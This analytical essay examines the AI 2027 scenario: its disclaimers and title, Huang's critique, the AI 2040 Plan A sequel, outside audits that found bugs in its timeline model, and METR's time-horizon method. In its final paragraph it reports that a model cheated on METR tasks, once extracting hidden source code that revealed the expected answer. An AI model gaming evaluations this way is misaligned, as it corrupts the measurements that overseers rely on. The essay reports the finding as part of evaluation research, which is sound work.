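In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, co-author Lifland said that on the big questions, such as misalignment and the government's role, the team wrote down what it thought most likely. It then had to add details that it knew were individually improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AIs' exact goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

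In its main disclaimer, near the top of the page, AI 2027 describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". In a footnote, the team wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but denied doing this and said it hoped the story wouldn't come true. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was "an epistemic project" and that the team was saving its many policy opinions for later work.

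The second ending was also partly a disclaimer. The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might have made the team look more certain than it was. They also wanted to work out what success would require, but found this difficult. They tried to write a version in which people made AI safe even though a pause of two or three months wasn't enough, but nothing they wrote seemed realistic.

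Outsiders can check whether the text recommends a policy, though not what its authors hoped for. It mostly avoids recommending one, consistent with its label. But the authors did want to change people's minds. Lifland says they chose to write a scenario partly because a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument, and was pleased that many readers came to think AI could advance quickly. The disclaimer doesn't cover this advocacy for a belief, because it only rules out advocating a course of action.

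### Saffron Huang's objection

Soon after the release, Saffron Huang, who researches the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, argued on social media that trying to predict AI outcomes "accurately" makes good outcomes less likely. Huang developed the argument in a Reboot podcast, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang also has a stake as an employee of an AI company, although the objection doesn't obviously favour Anthropic.

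The authors emphasise their forecasting records and research, then tell a smooth story in which each event leads to the next. Someone who hasn't thought much about AI is likely to conclude that experts have established what is coming. The authors state their hope that these events won't happen in a footnote to a box of background information. They also draw one line on a chart before saying that the error margins are very wide, and Huang says that by then they have already anchored the reader to the line.

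Huang also complains that the story hides the points where people could change course. In the story, businesses replace staff with AI almost as soon as research shows it is possible, although real managers don't behave like that. AI safety researchers hand their work to the systems they fear. Institutions and international coordination count for little, and the outcome depends on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6, so two people decide the fate of humanity. Huang wanted to know what drives AI progress and what anyone could do to redirect it.

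Huang also couldn't tell who the scenario was for. Huang thought people who work in AI would learn nothing from it about what to do, and newcomers would find the later parts too much like science fiction. A friend of Huang's in AI safety had found it depressing. Huang asked what the authors want instead, if they don't want this future.

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. The team would offer a positive vision and policy recommendations later, when people understood where things were heading by default and the recommendations would make more sense. He also thought there were no "adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than getting a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought this made sense but that Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence.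 Why not wait, and release the forecast and the recommendations together?

### How the reply has held up

Huang was right about AI 2027's reach. A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported almost a million visitors to the team's site and talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, said it had millions of readers, including the US vice-president, JD Vance. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of expectations, so Lifland, at least, had some idea of how large the audience might be. The team could have published an estimate of the audience at the launch, along with a guess at what those readers would do.

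A large audience is weak evidence of influence. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some readers saw this as a success, since a vice president was willing to discuss a pause at all. Others thought he had absorbed the scenario's account of an arms race but missed the danger of losing control. He would probably have worried about China anyway, so his answer isn't good evidence that the scenario moved him in either direction. AI 2027 also didn't include a recommendation for what someone in his position should do.

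The two endings only partly answer the charge of inevitability. They show that the outcome depends on a decision about how carefully to build superintelligence. But both branches share everything up to that decision, including the theft and the explosive growth in AI capabilities, and both end with superintelligence. Neither shows a future in which people choose not to build it, or in which it takes another ten years.

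I disagree with one part of Huang's argument, that forecasts should be empowering. If a few people would control the outcome, a forecaster who invented opportunities for everyone else would be misleading them. AI 2027 describes competition between the US and China as leaving little room to manoeuvre, and that may be right. Yet it could have marked the choices already in the story without becoming less accurate. OpenBrain keeps its second major model from the public, the president decides against nationalising the company, and extra security comes too late to stop the theft. A short note beside each, explaining what would probably have followed from the opposite choice, would have answered much of Huang's objection.

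*(The sentence above is the reader's to test: the committee vote is the only choice the authors followed both ways.)*

The team buried its assumptions less than Huang suggests, since it published separate research papers on timelines, computing power, security and the AIs' goals. But the story was less closely tied to this research than a reader would expect. Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of computing power and AI goals went into the story, while the timelines forecast came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. So a reader who opened the timelines forecast to learn how the team had arrived at 2027 would largely not find the answer there, and critics soon found faults in its model as well.

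Kokotajlo preferred a public conversation, and this has worked reasonably well. The team offered prizes for alternative scenarios and invited sceptics to bet against it. One writer produced a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. But Lifland was disappointed that so much attention had produced so few good alternatives.

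### A title with a year in it

The title "AI 2027" caused more trouble than the team expected. Lifland said it was one reason so many readers focused on the date, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast.

The year in *AI 2027* was the team's mode, the single year they thought most likely for the intelligence explosion. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his modal year, and because it "would be annoying to change".

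The AI Futures Project explained the gap between mode and median with an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and each would delay AI. None of them is likely, so a story made up of the most likely events leaves them all out. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one delay is almost twice as likely as none. A story without delays can therefore be the most likely single story and still probably be too fast.

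On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note near the top of the page. They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They also linked to their latest forecasts. By early 2026, according to Lifland, these had moved:

| Forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
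| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland's median for AI that automates coding | 2030 | 2032, for a slightly easier milestone |

The note is accurate and easy to find, but most people who come across the phrase "AI 2027" in a headline or a conversation will never visit the page where it appears. Even a label right next to a number can fail to prevent confusion. Lifland recalled that journalists attributed one set of published estimates to Kokotajlo although the label beside the graphs gave Lifland's name. The team responded by displaying Kokotajlo's numbers, since people would assume the numbers were his anyway.

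Kokotajlo has since said that the team surveyed its members about the name. Of his own three favourites, he said only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better in hindsight. A title without a year might have attracted fewer readers, though. Adding a subtitle such as "Our most likely year, though it will probably take longer" would have kept the year and put the caveat wherever the title appeared.

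### Checking the scenario against 2025

Putting dates in a scenario also lets people check it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the figure at about 75%.

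| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn (OpenAI) |
| A leading AI company reaches a $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything after April 2025 happens at 65% of the predicted speed, that period runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from roughly August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow. In February, their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

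The authors graded their own predictions, and some of their choices affected the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, but they thought this was a worse measure and led with the lower figure. They also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result.

However, a pace figure has a weakness that Huang's interviewer more or less anticipated. The interviewer suspected that if an event didn't happen on time, the team would reply that the general trend still held. Converting misses into a percentage does something similar, because it treats a wrong date as slow progress and leaves the story intact. The percentage measures only speed, so it can't show whether AIs will become misaligned or whether a committee will ignore the warnings.

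Most of those events come in 2027, and AI 2027 warned that its forecast was much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterwards. The team thought the leap in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. A decent grade for 2025 therefore adds only a little support to the most disputed part of the scenario. The bets are a stricter test. In one, an outside judge will decide whether AI has reached the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, with no partial credit for slower progress.

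### The recommendation

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project announced its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Alexander, who had a smaller part in writing AI 2040 than AI 2027 and isn't a listed author of it, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones (98.5% of them, the team estimates) and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. AI development would continue under a shared ceiling, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Those systems would spend years under heavy guard working on how to make superintelligence safe. Timewell's explainer on the plan lists the alternatives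 the document sketches, from racing at full speed to halting indefinitely.

*AI 2040* is labelled more clearly than *AI 2027*, because the word "plan" is in its title. The team also published odds, which Rodriguez and Cox report as a 5–20% chance that Plan A, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan, and he doesn't expect people to solve the problems in time. A reader who sees these numbers is unlikely to mistake the plan for a forecast, and the numbers are more informative than another disclaimer.

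The label is still incomplete, because the scenario is both a recommendation to one government and a conditional forecast of how the rest of the world would respond. Alexander says the team allowed itself to assume that America makes only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably and will try to undermine the plan when that benefits them. The team predicts, for instance, that China would agree to the deal and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become decisive. If such a project needed only three years, Plan A would be bad advice because the forecast behind it was wrong.

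Before Plan A came out, AXRP host Daniel Filan suggested that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* forecast what governments would do but included some wishful thinking about alignment. He said Plan A would forecast technical progress and include wishful thinking about governments. Lifland thought this was a good way to put it. Publishing the scenarios separately can show readers which parts are wishes, but a recommendation about the future will always contain predictions.

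### What the plan takes from the forecast

Plan A begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, and its urgency depends on superintelligence being due around 2030. Alexander acknowledges that if AI is only going to produce some clever gadgets in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much. A reader can therefore accept the forecast and reject the plan, but would have trouble accepting the plan without the forecast.

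The plan also benefits from the forecasters' reputation. Alexander introduces it by recalling Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" and calls the team the best AI forecasters alive. Their record is a good reason to take their view of AI progress seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their judgement on what China would sign or how inspectors would find hidden chips, since nobody has scored them on treaties. Huang's complaint about credentials applies more strongly to the plan than to *AI 2027*.

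The plan could also influence the forecast. A team that has spent a year on a plan for 2030 has a reason to dislike evidence that superintelligence is 20 years away. The revisions so far don't show whether this has happened. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later, from 2028 to 2030, while the team was developing the plan, which is evidence against such an influence. His forecasts then moved earlier. In February 2026 his median for full automation of coding was 2029. By late July, a few weeks after the plan's release, his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, even though that is a harder milestone.

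New evidence is enough to explain this revision, which a suspicious reader could call convenient. The team's own grading had moved from 65% to 75% in the same months, and Todd's scoring shows that most other forecasters had also been too slow. Outsiders can judge later revisions the same way, by asking whether the published reasons account for the size of the change.

### Together or apart

The best argument for releasing the two together is that AI 2027 reached millions of people without recommending anything they could do, and not all of them will have come back for the sequel. The team itself thought time was scarce, and the delay from April 2025 to July 2026 used up about a quarter of what remained before the start of 2030. The sequel was also less certain than Kokotajlo's reply to Huang implied. A few weeks after AI 2027's launch, the team wrote only that it "may" start working on policy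 recommendations.

Publishing the two together would also have made the authors' aims clear. Huang's interviewer pointed out that climate scientists often present a projection along with the action it seems to call for. Readers can then see what the scientists want and take that into account.

But Plan A took most of a year of the team's time. If they had held back *AI 2027* until Plan A was ready, the predictions for 2025 would have come out after that year was over, too late to test as forecasts. Because *AI 2027* came out first, readers of Plan A in July 2026 could check how the team's earlier predictions had done.

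Separation also made *AI 2027* easier to discuss with people who would have opposed the plan. Lifland noted that some readers disagreed with the scenario and still thought it worth reading. Someone who opposes any deal with China can argue about the speed of AI progress without first arguing about a treaty. If *AI 2027* had included the treaty, opponents of the treaty would have had a reason to dismiss the forecast, and supporters would have had a reason to scrutinize it less.

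I think the team was right to publish the forecast first, but it withheld too much. In April 2025 it could also have published a page saying what the authors would change if they could, which decisions in the story mattered most and how unsure they were about the remedy. Kokotajlo already had such opinions and was willing to discuss them in interviews. The page could have been a separate document, so that people could use the forecast without accepting it.

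Plan A should state which of its proposals still make sense if the forecast is wrong. Rodriguez and Cox list some smaller measures that Kokotajlo supports, including chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. If superintelligence were 30 years away, whistleblower protection would still be worth having, but a deal signed in 2028 or 2029 to hold back AI for a decade would be much harder to justify.

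## Publishing outside criticism: the audit of the AI 2027 timeline model

Plan A's urgency depends on the forecast behind it, so it matters whether anyone outside the AI Futures Project has checked that forecast. In April 2025, the team published a timeline model in support of *AI 2027*, along with the code, and offered money to people who found mistakes. Two volunteers found mistakes that moved one of the model's main dates by more than two years.

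### From 15 minutes to ten years

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. It used two methods. The critics focused mostly on the simpler one, which extends METR's time-horizon trend to a level that would amount to full coding ability.

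In early 2025 the best AI model had a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Nobody knows what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Both thought the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, which is between the seven-month trend since 2019 and the 3.5-month trend since the start of 2024.

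With 2,000 working hours in a year, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is about six years, which would put the superhuman coder in 2031. The date moves earlier if AI speeds up AI research along the way, as the model assumes, and if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance to this "superexponential" growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. The model also adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. With all of this included, both forecasters' medians were in 2027.

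### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Within weeks of the release, Peter Johnson, posting on Reddit and the forum LessWrong, noticed that the superexponential case hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. Added together, they make a geometric series:

4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

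Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around January 2029, whatever it was in April 2025. The table shows how long it takes to reach a ten-year horizon, without any speed-up of research, from the real starting point and from an absurd one that critics tried.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
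|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the result by more than 13 years if the doubling time stays constant, but by only about eight months if it shrinks.

Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that they had implemented the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way that didn't work for arbitrary starting points. They gave a fuller defence in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which ties the doubling time to how capable the AI is. A horizon of nanoseconds would therefore double more slowly than today's, and anyone who lowers the starting point should move the whole curve to a later date.

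This answers the nanosecond example but not the practical problem, which is that the date in the superexponential case depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each were 8% shorter, the doubling times would add up to 56 months. At 5%, they would add up to 90 months, which means late 2032. The original model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so more than 40% of its runs depended on a guess with no range around it. The team later said it hadn't spent much time considering alternatives to this kind of curve.

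The team has two arguments for expecting doublings to get easier. The first is that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite time horizon. A curve that reaches infinity by some date has to grow faster than an exponential. METR's researchers made the same point. The second is that very long projects mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project may have little left to learn before it can manage a two-year one.

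Both arguments apply better to an AI that can already work alone for months than to one that manages 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial between weeks and months. He also estimated how much easier later doublings would be, without looking at what his answers meant for the model. His answers implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last from hours to weeks, and about 30% easier from weeks to years. By these estimates, a flat 10% was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

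Past data can't settle which curve is right either. The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, fitted two different curves to METR's measurements and found that they matched the data almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. The AI 2027 team said this part of titotal's critique would have fit well on the team's own blog.

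### The errors in the code and the charts

titotal published the critique in June 2025, and it was almost as long as the write-up it examined. Its most useful test was to run the model backwards. A model of how AI speeds up research should give sensible values for the past as well as the future, but this one implied that AI had made research slower a few years earlier than it would have been without any AI.

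The cause was a bug. Lifland had estimated that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder, and the program had to estimate the speeds in between. He meant it to interpolate the gain over research without AI, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Research would then have been 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. The code interpolated between the full 1.1 and 8.5 instead and got 3.06. According to *Response to titotal's critique*, fixing this alone moves the original model's median nine months later.

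In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and estimated when AI would match the best humans on it. They fitted a curve to past scores, which pointed to 2026. titotal found that the simulation never used the curve. It used a range supplied by each forecaster instead: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The write-up did include both ranges, which titotal accepted after first saying it didn't, but many readers would have assumed that the forecast used the curve. The team has since added a sentence explaining that it didn't. The team also agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it from the next model.

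The third problem was that the team had widely shared a chart whose steep curve through METR's data didn't come from the timeline model. The team had drawn the curve separately, making each doubling 15% easier than the last instead of 10%, and later found a bug in that calculation too. Lifland had meant to replace it with a real model run but ran out of time. When new AI models landed near the curve, Scott Alexander wrote that they seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo said they were consistent with the forecast but that it was far too early to call.

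The team apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened its own case. The real model predicted slower progress in 2025 than the chart showed, so the new results would have looked more impressive next to the model's real forecast. The team is probably right, but for several months readers were comparing new AI models with a line that couldn't be used to test the published forecast.

### What the criticism changed

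The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. After the team addressed their points and made a few smaller fixes of its own, the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Most of this change came before titotal's critique. Lifland had revised the model in May in response to earlier feedback, and its median was already 2029. titotal credited the May version with replacing the 10% with a range and showing how much the results depended on different assumptions.

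The documentation on the website now also includes dated edits, an admission of the bug and a disclaimer, added in December 2025, that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Outsiders can check the edits against an unrevised copy on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*.

The critics persuaded the team to improve its code and clarify its labels, but the team moved away from them on the most important assumption. It now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

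It is harder to say whether the corrections changed the authors' own forecasts. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was already later than the median from either of his models, because he had allowed for factors they left out. The team then built a new model, partly with titotal's points in mind, so the criticism may explain some of his later move from 2030 to 2032. Few readers are likely to have noticed the criticism or the corrections, because *AI 2027* went viral but, as the team points out, its timeline model did not.

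### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theory behind it nor a good record against past data. People should make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and avoid any that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

The team replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away, and one who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it may be close. Since the student has to guess anyway, the team thinks intuition combined with a rough model is better than intuition alone. It also agrees with titotal about making robust plans, but says some of them must work if AGI comes soon.

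The law school example shows that people need some probability, but it doesn't show that they need this model. Extending METR's trend at 4.5 months per doubling gives 2031 with Lifland's ten-year requirement and early 2029 with Jurkovic's. A student would probably make the same choice with any of these dates. Someone thinking of spending their savings might choose differently depending on the date, and would want to know that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from 55% to 30% because volunteers read the code.

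A better reason to publish a rough model is that other people can find out what is wrong with it. titotal could run Lifland's assumptions backwards only because Lifland had written them down as a program. If Lifland had just announced a hunch that AI would automate coding by 2027, nobody could have found a nine-month error in it.

Critics can also ask too much of such a model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a LessWrong post that expresses gratitude for the substance of titotal's work, objects that titotal demands a very close match with past data throughout and in places goes too far. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and the earliest came from models that could barely do the tasks. Progress since then hasn't shown that the model's forecasts were too fast. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.5 months, it would have reached about an hour and a half by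 April 2026, or just under two hours if the doubling time had kept shrinking. By then it had passed three hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, and a faster steady trend would explain the result as well as a superexponential one.

### Bets, prizes and separate names

The payments to titotal and Johnson came from a standing offer. *AI 2027* promised $100 for each error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. titotal also wrote a scenario, *Slopworld*, but said it wasn't a forecast.

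Some sceptics bet against the team. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and Guillermo Rauch will judge the result. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Kokotajlo. Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves at least as accurate by April 2028 and receive $100 if it doesn't, so the bet makes sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning. The judges will come from a list that includes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the top three AI models of the day. In the post announcing the bet, a team member disagreed with Kokotajlo and said these odds were practically giving Kulveit money.

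The sums are small, but the bets have named parties, dates and judges, so the team can't quietly reinterpret what it predicted. The bets cover less disagreement than they could, because most offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The team said it would prefer to bet on what would happen if there were one.

The AI 2027 team's most useful practice is publishing each person's forecast separately. In April 2025, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder and Jurkovic gave 2028. They published these alongside a median of 2033 from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch. A single average would have hidden the five-year gap between the earliest and latest medians. The team still publishes separate forecasts, although its 2026 updates include only the authors' own.

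### How the model changed in 2026

On December 31, 2025, the team replaced the model. The new one starts its simulations in 2012, so readers can check each run against the past, and they can change the settings on a website. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reader's test showed that the assumption the critics had disputed matters to the forecast. When the reader stopped the doublings from getting easier, the Automated Coder didn't arrive until 2042.

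| Median for the Automated Coder | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The April changes came from new evidence and new judgements. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) added recent AI models and METR's revised data, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

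In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of the case against the method, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon would mean that AI could take over coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how much doubling times will shorten, which leads to very different dates. Johnson and titotal had made the same point about the shortening more than a year earlier, though the update doesn't credit them.

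The authors kept the time-horizon method but added two others. The one they trust most uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI's help. In its simple version, the gain over working without AI doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers now work twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that working 20 times as fast would mean an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

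This method is easier to argue with because each number describes something engineers can observe, but they don't yet agree on what they observe. METR's study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, an estimate METR considers too low. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated a speedup of about 4 times, which the authors suspect is too high. If the other two numbers stay the same, a starting speedup of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and a starting speedup of 4 gives September 2027.

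The other new method extends the trend in AI companies' revenue to a level that the authors guess would correspond to an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considers a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same three people chose the numbers for every method and all three methods feed into the same larger model. The authors admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before settling his own estimates for it.

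They also cleared up an ambiguity that makes the earlier dates harder to compare. Some authors had been forecasting what would actually happen, and others what would happen if nothing slowed AI down. From August, all the forecasts assume the fastest pace that is technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments to intervene would need to add time to every date in the last column.

### What a commissioned audit would add

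In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models among the field's main weaknesses. They want AI timeline models to get the same kind of adversarial checking as climate and economic models. Reviewers would challenge the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. They would work in several institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models forecast.

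Volunteers did much of this work for *AI 2027*, and the team deserves credit for making it possible. But they worked on what interested them, when they had time. titotal examined only one of the five research supplements, after hundreds of thousands of people had visited the website, and was "not super excited" about doing another review when asked about the replacement model. The larger model that produced the 2026 dates has had no comparable published review, and a bounty of $100 per error is unlikely to attract one.

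At present the team decides which criticisms count as errors, how much to pay for them and how large their effect was. A commissioned auditor would have a fixed task and a deadline before publication. Changing the starting horizon and running the model backwards are both easy tests, and the team has said the second would have revealed the nine-month bug. The auditor could also interview the forecasters about where each number came from and rank the assumptions by how much each one changes the forecast date, as reviewers did for the Dutch power-line estimate. After the team revised the model, the auditor would run it again.

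If the AI Futures Project paid its own auditor, the auditor would depend on it much as Epoch AI depended on OpenAI for FrontierMath. It would be better if an outside funder paid and the contract guaranteed publication whatever the result. An audit also takes time, and the team was working right up to its deadline in April 2025.

An auditor could have insisted that the summary give two dates, one assuming that doublings will keep getting shorter and one assuming that they won't, even though no auditor could have told the team whether they will. Lifland's analysis of how much the shortening assumption matters went into an appendix a month after publication.

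## Reporting a trend without a recommendation: METR and Epoch AI

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* started from a trend that METR had measured. METR publishes that trend without recommending a response, although it advises governments in other work. Epoch AI has a stricter rule and recommends no policies. Both groups leave readers to draw their own conclusions, so it matters that readers get the qualifications along with the numbers.

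### From timing people to a doubling time

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable human time, it may use an expert's estimate. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark the answers.

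An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, and t is how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8 and (t / h)^b is a quarter, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR found about this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

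Two numbers describe the whole curve, so a model's 80% horizon can fall even when the model improves. Suppose a model gets better at very long tasks, so that its 50% horizon rises from 60 to 72 minutes while b falls from 1 to 0.8. Its 80% horizon then drops from 15 minutes to under 13, although the model hasn't got worse at anything.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. For example, if the line rises from one hour to eight hours in 21 months, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every seven months.

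A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Seven months, then less than four

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. According to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the horizon had by then doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months during 2024. The faster pace has continued, and after METR's November 2026 update, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. It also said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working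 week.

Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

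The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR raised this to 31 (METR, 2026), which cut the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite adds much longer tasks, but most of its figures for how long humans take are estimates, so the working-week figure is less reliable than the 59-minute figure from early 2025.

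METR's choices also matter more at this end of the scale. In March 2026 it fixed a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, according to a staff note for METR (2026). In June METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

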